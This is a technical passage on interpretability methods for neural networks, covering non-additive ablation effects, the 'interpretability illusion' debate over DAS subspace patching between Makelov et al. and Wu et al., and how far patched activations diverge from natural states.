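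Ablating the 26 circuit heads in GPT-2 small lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. Ablating a part again had a larger effect than ablating the whole, this time without any learned direction, and this held for 860 of the 1,000 pairs. The other 118 heads account for the gap. Ablating them lowered the logit difference by 1.44 when the circuit was intact, but raised it by 1.08 when the circuit was already ablated.

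The additive rule would not have predicted this reversal. Both groups have a positive effect when ablated alone, so the rule predicts that ablating everything does more damage than ablating either group.

MLPs interact too. Vaidvanathan and colleagues tested sentences of the form "The war lasted from the year 1732 to the year 17", which the model should complete with a number above 32. Ablating MLP 1 lowered the score by 0.374, and ablating MLP 2 lowered it by 0.517. Ablating both lowered it by 1.107, more than the 0.891 total of the separate effects. Each MLP partly compensates for the loss of the other, so measuring them separately understates their combined effect.

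Researchers often test their methods on transformers that the compiler Tracr builds from short programs. Vaidvanathan and colleagues found essentially no interaction in 99 of 129 such transformers. A method that assumes additive effects could pass these tests and still fail on a trained language model.

### When a probe direction beat the full vector

Interaction and opposing parts could each explain a result on multiple-choice questions. In *When Models Decide and When They Bind*, Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) trained a linear probe on the state at the line break after each answer option. The probe predicted whether the model would choose that option. They then patched either the full state or only its component along the probe's weights.

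Wong and colleagues made corrupted prompts by moving either the letters or the answers. Suppose the clean prompt lists "(A) white" and "(B) grey", and white is the right answer. If the answers move, the corrupted prompt lists "(A) grey" and "(B) white". The clean prompt's state after "(A) white" could then be copied to the corrupted prompt's option A, matching by letter, or to its option containing "white", matching by content. The scores below are the share of the clean answer's lost logit that each patch restored.

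| Model | What moved | Matched by | Probe direction | Full state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letter | Content | −0.01 | 1.02 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Letter | Letter | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Content | Content | −0.28 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | Content | Letter | 0.75 | 0.18 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letter | Content | 0.05 | 0.76 |
| Qwen3-8B | Letter | Letter | 0.45 | 0.72 |
| Qwen3-8B | Content | Content | 0.00 | 0.71 |
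| Qwen3-8B | Content | Letter | 0.38 | 0.91 |

In one of the eight settings, the probe direction restored 0.75, far more than the 0.18 restored by the full state. The additive rule implies that the rest of the state contributed about 0.18 − 0.75 = −0.57.

Wong and colleagues suggest that patching the full state puts information about "white" at a position that follows the word "grey", and that this mismatch disrupts the answer. On this account, patching only the probe direction would change the mark for a correct option without changing the information about its content. This is plausible, but the same full-state patch restored 0.91 in Qwen, so the mismatch can't be harmful in every model.

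Part of the direction's effect might also come from its position between Δ and the gradient, as in the 1.207 example. This seems less likely for a probe than for DAS, because the probe was trained on states and labels, without information about the effect of a patch, though a probe can still end up at such an angle by chance.

A third possibility is that the effects don't add up, because the direction works differently when the rest of the state also changes. Patching everything except the probe direction would distinguish this from real opposition. A result near −0.57 would mean that the rest of the state opposes the answer by itself, while a result near zero would mean that the two parts interact.

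Another reason for caution is that the score uses only the logit of the clean answer, so it also rises if a patch increases the logits of all four letters.

In a second experiment, Wong and colleagues patched a subspace from a probe that distinguishes all four answers. At the last token before the answer, the patch restored more than 100% of the lost logit, so the model favoured the clean answer more strongly than it did on the clean prompt. They interpret this overshoot as a sign that the subspace isolates a component that strongly influences behaviour. The 1.207 example also overshoots, even though its direction mixes the relevant neuron with one that never changes.

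## When a patch produces an effect the network does not

The direction in the 1.207 example overshot, but it included the neuron that distinguishes the two inputs. A patch can also reproduce the source's output exactly without changing the neuron that normally produces that output.

### A neuron that never varies

*Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, by Makelov, Lange and Nanda, demonstrates this with a network of three neurons. The network takes a number x, sets its neurons to (x, 0, x), and outputs 2h₂ + h₃, which equals x. The first neuron varies with the input but has no effect on the output. The second would affect the output if it changed, but it is 0 on every input. The network therefore passes x to the output only through the third neuron.

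Suppose the base input is 1 and the source input is 5:

| What one patches | Patched state | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | (1, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Third neuron | (1, 0, 5) | 5 |
| First and second neurons | (5, 0, 1) | 1 |
| Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 | (3, 2, 1) | 5 |
| Direction (1, −1, 0)/√2 | (3, −2, 1) | −3 |

Patching along (1, 1, 0)/√2 makes the sum of the first two neurons match the source's. That sum is 1 in the base run and 5 in the source run, so the patch adds 2 to each neuron. The second neuron rises from 0 to 2, which adds 4 to the output because its weight is 2. The network now outputs 5, as it does on the source input, although the third neuron is still 1. Copying the source values of the first two neurons instead leaves the output at 1.

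Makelov and colleagues call the first neuron's direction causally disconnected, because no value along it changes the output. They call the second neuron's direction dormant, because values copied from other inputs barely change the output, although different values would. In a direction that mixes the two, the disconnected part supplies the variation and the dormant part supplies the effect on the output. They call this an interpretability illusion, because the patch seems to show that the direction carries x through the network.

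The two parts don't have to be equal. If a direction lies between the first two axes, at an angle α to the first, patching along it has sin 2α times the effect of copying the whole state. The factor is 1 at 45° and still 0.34 at 10°, where the direction lies almost entirely along a neuron with no effect.

### The order of two names in GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues looked for the illusion in GPT-2 small using indirect object identification, a task in which the model has to complete a sentence with the name that occurs only once. Kevin Wang and colleagues had found that four attention heads in layers 7 and 8 signal whether the repeated name came first or second. Heads in layers 9 to 11 use this signal to find the other name. The MLP in layer 8 lies between the two groups of heads, but Wang and colleagues found no significant contribution from it.

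Makelov and colleagues used DAS to learn one direction among this MLP's neurons and another in the residual stream after layer 8, both at the last token. They tested the directions on sentences with new names, objects, places and wording. Each patch copied values between two sentences with the same names in the opposite order, so a successful patch should make the model favour the repeated name.

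They measured success as

1 − (patched logit difference)/(ordinary logit difference)

A score of 0% means no effect, and 100% means the two names end up with equal logits. A negative score means the patch made the model more confident of the right answer.

They also split each direction into a part that affects what comes next and a part that doesn't. For the MLP, the part with no effect is the one that W₂, the matrix from the neurons back to the residual stream, maps to zero. Every part of the residual stream affects at least one later layer, so there they used the part that has no effect on three of the name-copying heads.

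| What they patched | Cut in logit difference | Predictions flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Whole MLP layer | −8% | 0.0% |
| MLP direction | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| Its read part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Its unread part | 0% | 0.0% |
| Whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| Residual direction | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| Its read part | 127.5% | 63.1% |
| Its unread part | 13.9% | 0.4% |

The table's caption in the 2024 conference version of *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* defines 100% as no change, which contradicts the paper's text and numbers. Patching the unread part of the MLP direction can't affect the output, so it should score 100% on the caption's scale, but it scored 0%.

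The logit difference is normally about 3.3, so the model gives the right name about 27 times the probability of the other. Patching the MLP direction cuts the logit difference by 46.7%, which moves the output towards the source's answer and reduces that ratio to about 6. Copying the whole MLP layer, which contains this direction, instead raises the logit difference slightly and moves the output away from the source's answer.

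### Testing for the illusion

Removing the unread part of the MLP direction reduced its effect from 46.7% to 13.5%. A direction the model really used should have kept most of its effect, as the residual direction did. Like many other DAS directions, the residual direction had a larger effect than patching the whole state, but that effect didn't depend on an unread part.

Makelov and colleagues also found that the unread part of the MLP direction separated the two name orders much more clearly than the read part did. The two parts had lengths of 0.65 and 0.75, close to the equal mixture that gives the largest effect in the three-neuron network.

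A third test measured what the MLP adds to the residual stream along the direction to which the name-copying heads are most sensitive. This contribution barely depended on the order of the names without a patch, but depended on it strongly after the patch. By contrast, along the DAS direction in the residual stream, only the heads that Wang and colleagues had identified made contributions that changed with the order of the names.

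To test whether the MLP holds the order of the names in a larger subspace, of which a single direction captures only a part, Makelov and colleagues trained a 100-dimensional subspace. Patching it cut the logit difference by 62%. They then split each of its 100 directions into a read and an unread part and patched all 200 parts together. The effect fell to 17%, even though the new subspace contains the old one. Patching both parts corresponds to copying the first two neurons whole in the small network, which stops the disconnected part from pushing the dormant part to a new value. The same procedure in the residual stream left the effect at about 200%.

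In the most telling test, Makelov and colleagues kept the model's own layer 8 and ran an MLP with random weights beside it on the same input. They trained DAS on the random MLP's neurons and added the change that the patch caused in the random MLP's output to the real layer's output. The resulting direction had an even stronger effect than the one in the trained MLP. Because a random MLP has learned nothing about names, finding such a direction in the trained MLP is not evidence that training put it there.

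### Changing facts

In a second set of experiments, Makelov and colleagues chose 40 pairs of facts that GPT-2 XL, a model with 1.5 billion parameters, recalled correctly, such as the locations of two landmarks. For each pair, they trained a direction in an MLP layer so that patching along it would make the model give the second landmark's city for the first landmark, and they repeated this at different depths. The patches often changed the answer, but the effect disappeared when they removed the unread part. Copying the whole MLP layer had a negligible effect. The difference between the two landmarks' activations was almost parallel to the unread part, with a cosine similarity of about 0.9.

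These patches are closely related to a method for editing a model's facts. ROME, which Meng and colleagues introduced in 2022, changes an MLP's output matrix from W₂ to W₂ + abᵀ, where a and b are two vectors. Let u_base and u_source be the MLP's activations for the two landmarks, and let v be the patched direction. Makelov and colleagues show that the edit and the patch give the same MLP output at the base landmark if

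a = ((u_source − u_base)·v) W₂v and b·u_base = 1

The edit and the patch had nearly the same effect on the model's answers in the tests, even though the edit applies to every later input and the patch applies to one token in one run.

They also did the reverse, approximating ROME's edits with changes along a single direction. The approximation was close in layers 20 to 35. When they removed the unread part of that direction, every success score fell below 0.001, where 1 is complete success. This may explain an odd result by Hase and colleagues, who found that ROME can change a fact by editing a layer that doesn't seem to store it. An edit can create a route from the subject to the new answer, so its success doesn't show where the old answer was stored.

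### Why MLP layers are vulnerable

Makelov and colleagues expect the same problem in any MLP that lies between two components communicating through the residual stream. W₂ can usually produce any direction in the residual stream, so some combination of neurons can write the signal that the later component uses, even if the MLP normally doesn't, and this combination is the dormant direction. The MLP also receives the earlier component's signal as part of its input, and much of that signal survives in the unread part of the neurons' activations, which supplies the disconnected direction.

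This argument is based on the architecture and supported by evidence from two tasks in GPT-2 models. It suggests that illusory directions probably exist in many layers, but it doesn't show how often a search would choose one over a direction the network uses. Makelov and colleagues recommend running DAS in the residual stream, where no signal at that token position can bypass the patch, and then checking any direction it finds by other methods.

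### The reply

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, reject the word "illusion" and regard the effects as discoveries about how networks spread information over neurons. Several of them had developed DAS, and Geiger is also an author of the conference version of the paper they criticise.

Their first objection is that the test for the illusion also rejects the third neuron, which the network does use to compute its output. The output weights are (0, 2, 1), so the third neuron's direction, (0, 0, 1), splits into an unread part, (0, −0.4, 0.8), and a read part, (0, 0.4, 0.2). With a base of 1 and a source of 5, patching with only the read part gives an output of 1.8, so only 20% of the effect remains.

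That figure depends on leaving the read part at its original length of 0.45. The usual formula for patching along a direction requires a length of 1. Rescaling the read part to that length gives (0, 2, 1)/√5. The patch then produces the state (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so the third neuron keeps its full effect. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would make the loss larger, but the calculation shows the opposite.

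The test still can't identify the working neuron here. Because the network has one output, it reads only one direction. After rescaling, the misleading direction has the same read part, so both directions pass. Without rescaling, the misleading direction keeps 40% of its effect, twice as much as the third neuron. The objection is therefore right about the small network, though for a different reason from the one Wu and colleagues give. GPT-2's MLP writes to 768 dimensions, so two directions can have very different read parts and the test can distinguish them.

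Their second objection is that the effect in GPT-2 is too small to matter. When they trained DAS themselves, patching flipped the answer as intended in 70% of cases in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. They interpret 4% as a failure to find any relevant structure. They also warn that measuring an effect by the drop in logit difference can exaggerate it. If a patch reduces the probability of the right name from 0.505 to 0.5025, the logit difference falls by about half, even though the probability has barely changed.

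The warning is sound, but GPT-2's output on this task isn't close to even odds. The odds fall from about 27 to 1 to about 6 to 1. Makelov and colleagues argue that a single component can matter without flipping the answer, because several heads signal the order of the names. Three components that each removed half of the original logit difference would together reverse it.

Wu and colleagues trained a direction on each attention head in layer 8 separately, and none of these directions flipped any predictions. Heads 6 and 10, the two that mattered most when they left out one head at a time, together flipped less than 20%. A direction in the output of the whole attention layer flipped about 48%. By the standard they apply to the MLP, each head would also count as containing no relevant structure.

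Their criticism of the experiments on facts is stronger. Makelov and colleagues trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. With thousands of adjustable numbers and one example, DAS can easily find a direction that only makes the model return the source's answer, and that direction would probably not work for other facts. The experiments show that misleading directions exist, but not that DAS would find them when trained on many facts and tested on new ones.

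### What the two sides disagree about

Further experiments could settle the factual part of this dispute. One could train DAS on many pairs of facts and check whether the directions it finds still depend on their unread parts. One could also patch several MLPs together to see whether their partial effects add up to a changed answer. The two groups already agree on the main measurements in GPT-2.

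They disagree about what counts as an explanation. In the three-neuron network, the first two neurons can be described as taking no part in the computation, or as containing two directions whose effects of +4 and −4 cancel whenever the network runs normally. Both descriptions give the right output for every input. Rotating the axes also changes which direction carries x to the output. With the axes (1, 1, 0)/√2, (−1, 1, −2)/√6 and (−1, 1, 1)/√3, the first carries x, the second varies without affecting the output, and the third would affect the output if it varied, but it never does. Makelov and colleagues point this out and use the small network only as an illustration.

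Wu and colleagues see this as a case in which a network has more than one correct high-level description. Makelov and colleagues anticipate this view and argue that components such as MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units because they seem to do different jobs in trained models. They also think it unlikely that so many layers would contain strong effects that cancel almost exactly. Wu and colleagues don't discuss the MLP with random weights in their reply, and the main text of Makelov and colleagues' conference version doesn't address that reply.

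That experiment seems decisive against the common inference that a working patch shows what an MLP learned in training. If a patch works equally well in an untrained MLP, it can't show that training made the MLP carry the order of the names. A researcher who only wants to control the output can still use any direction whose patch works.

### States that no input produces

Wu and colleagues accept that real inputs usually reach only part of a network's state space. They suggest that ordinary patches stay within that part by construction. This is true when a patch copies the whole state, but not when it copies only some of the neurons. In the small network, the first and third neurons are equal on every input, so even patching the third neuron alone produces (1, 0, 5), a state that no input can produce.

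Grant and colleagues prove in general that copying single coordinates between enough pairs of states from a class will produce a state outside the region that contains them, unless that region is a box with sides parallel to the axes. For example, suppose that all the states for a class lie within a circle of radius r centred at (0, 0). The states (r, 0) and (0, r) are both on its edge. Taking the first coordinate from (r, 0) and the second from (0, r) gives (r, r), which is r√2 from the centre and therefore outside the circle.

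They then measured how far three common interventions move the states of trained networks:

- Mean-difference patching shifts a state by the difference between two average states.
- A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites a state as a combination of a few learned features, and the researcher replaces the state with this reconstruction.
- Boundless DAS is a form of DAS that also learns how many dimensions to patch. Grant and colleagues tested it in a language model with 7 billion parameters.

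For each intervention, they measured the distance between a natural state and its altered version. They also measured the earth mover's distance between the set of natural states and the set of altered ones, which is the smallest average distance the points of one set must move to turn it into the other. The two measures can differ greatly. If an intervention swaps two states at 0 and 10, each state moves by 10, but the earth mover's distance is 0 because the set hasn't changed. The earth mover's distance is therefore the better test of whether patched states look natural.

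Two samples of natural states differ a little by chance, so Grant and colleagues used that difference as a baseline. All three interventions produced states that differed from natural ones by more than this baseline, even though such methods can change behaviour as intended with high accuracy. Grant and colleagues stress that this difference alone doesn't invalidate the methods or their findings.

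### Harmless and harmful divergence

A change to a state is harmless to a calculation if it doesn't alter the result. For a weight matrix W, any change v with Wv = 0 is harmless, because W(h + v) = Wh for every state h. Grant and colleagues extend this to ψ, the whole computation that follows a layer. A change v is harmless for a set of states X if ψ(x + v) = ψ(x) for every x in X. They also describe a subspace that affects the output only through the signs of its values. A patch could make those values ten times larger than usual without affecting the output, if it kept their signs.

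Whether divergence is harmful depends on what the patch is used to show. In the three-neuron network, patching the third neuron gives (1, 0, 5) and patching the misleading direction gives (3, 2, 1). Both differ from the natural state (5, 0, 5) by a vector that the output weights map to zero, so both are harmless if the claim is only that the output will be 5. The misleading patch is harmful if the claim is about which neurons produce that output, because the third neuron supplies all 5 in the natural state, while after the patch the second supplies 4 and the third supplies 1. Grant and colleagues also note that a change can be harmless to a matrix multiplication as a whole and still mislead someone about its individual terms.

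You also can't tell from the size of the divergence which patch is misleading. The natural states all have the form (t, 0, t). The nearest one to (1, 0, 5) is about 2.8 away, and the nearest one to (3, 2, 1) is about 2.4 away. The patch to the neuron the network actually uses therefore moves the state further from its natural range than the misleading patch does.

Grant and colleagues describe two ways divergence can be harmful. An unnatural state can activate a hidden pathway that produces the expected answer, as the second neuron does here. It can also change the network's behaviour in ways that the test doesn't reveal. As a constructed example, suppose a network outputs h₁ + c·ReLU(h₂ − 5), where h₂ never exceeds 5 on natural inputs and c is 0 in every prompt the researcher tests. A patch that raises h₂ to 8 doesn't change the output in those prompts, but it would add 3 in any prompt where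 c is 1.

Grant and colleagues offer a partial remedy, which they present as a first step. They add a second term, the counterfactual latent loss, to the training objective for the patched subspace. It penalises divergence between patched and natural states. With Boundless DAS in the 7-billion-parameter model, this reduced the divergence without reducing the accuracy with which patches changed behaviour. A modified version penalises divergence only along the dimensions that affect behaviour. It made patches work better on inputs unlike those used in training, but this was shown only on synthetic tasks.

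In the small network, the only direction that gives the source's output without leaving the natural states is (1, 0, 1)/√2, which turns (1, 0, 1) into (5, 0, 5). A strong enough penalty on all divergence would therefore rule out the misleading direction. But it would also rule out patching the third neuron alone, and the remaining direction gives the first neuron, which has no effect, as much weight as the third. Keeping patched states natural prevents them from activating a dormant pathway, but it doesn't identify the neurons that the network uses.

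### Two kinds of artefact

Patching a subset of neurons gives every neuron a value from one of the two runs, so any artefact must come from the combination of values. In the two-circle network, copying one circle's position from a run on 2 into a run on 0 made the network output 3. No input produces the patched state. The closest state that an input does produce is the one for 3, about 1.2 away, compared with about 1.6 for 0 and 1.9 for 2.

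Patching along an oblique direction, one that mixes several neurons, can also give individual neurons values they have in neither run. In the three-neuron example, the patch sets the first neuron to 3 and the second to 2. The first neuron would be 3 on an input of 3, but the second is 0 on every input.

The two kinds need different checks, as these two examples show:

| Check | One circle patched | Direction (1, 1, 0)/√2 patched |
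|---|---|---|
| Does each neuron have a value that it takes on some input? | Yes | No, the second neuron is at 2 |
| Does any input produce the whole state? | No | No |
| Does copying the affected neurons whole give the same effect? | Yes, the patch already does this | No, the effect disappears |
| Does either ordinary run give this output? | No, the top answer is 3 | Yes, the source run gives 5 |

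Checking each neuron separately cannot detect an impossible combination of values. In a wide layer, it may also miss an oblique patch. If a patch moves the state by 10 along a direction spread evenly over 3,072 neurons, each neuron changes by only about 0.18, which may be well within its usual range. Measuring the layer's output along a direction that later components use, as Makelov and colleagues did, is more sensitive because it adds up these small changes.

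Copying the affected neurons whole is a useful check on an oblique patch, but the researcher has to choose the right neurons to copy. In the small network, copying all three neurons gives an output of 5, the same as the misleading patch, because it includes the third neuron. The problem shows up only when the first two are copied without the third. A direction in a real layer usually involves nearly every neuron, so the natural checks there are patching the whole layer and removing the unread part.

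The 2026 experiments by Tanyel and Ayvaz give some idea of how common the problem is for trained directions. At about 24% of the places they tested, DAS had a significant effect but whole-state patching had no significant positive one. These effects were mostly small, and they may not all come from dormant pathways, since two parts of a state can also cancel each other on natural inputs. For subsets of neurons, Grant and colleagues proved that enough patches will produce impossible combinations in most networks, but their proof doesn't give a rate or show how often such combinations change a researcher's conclusion.
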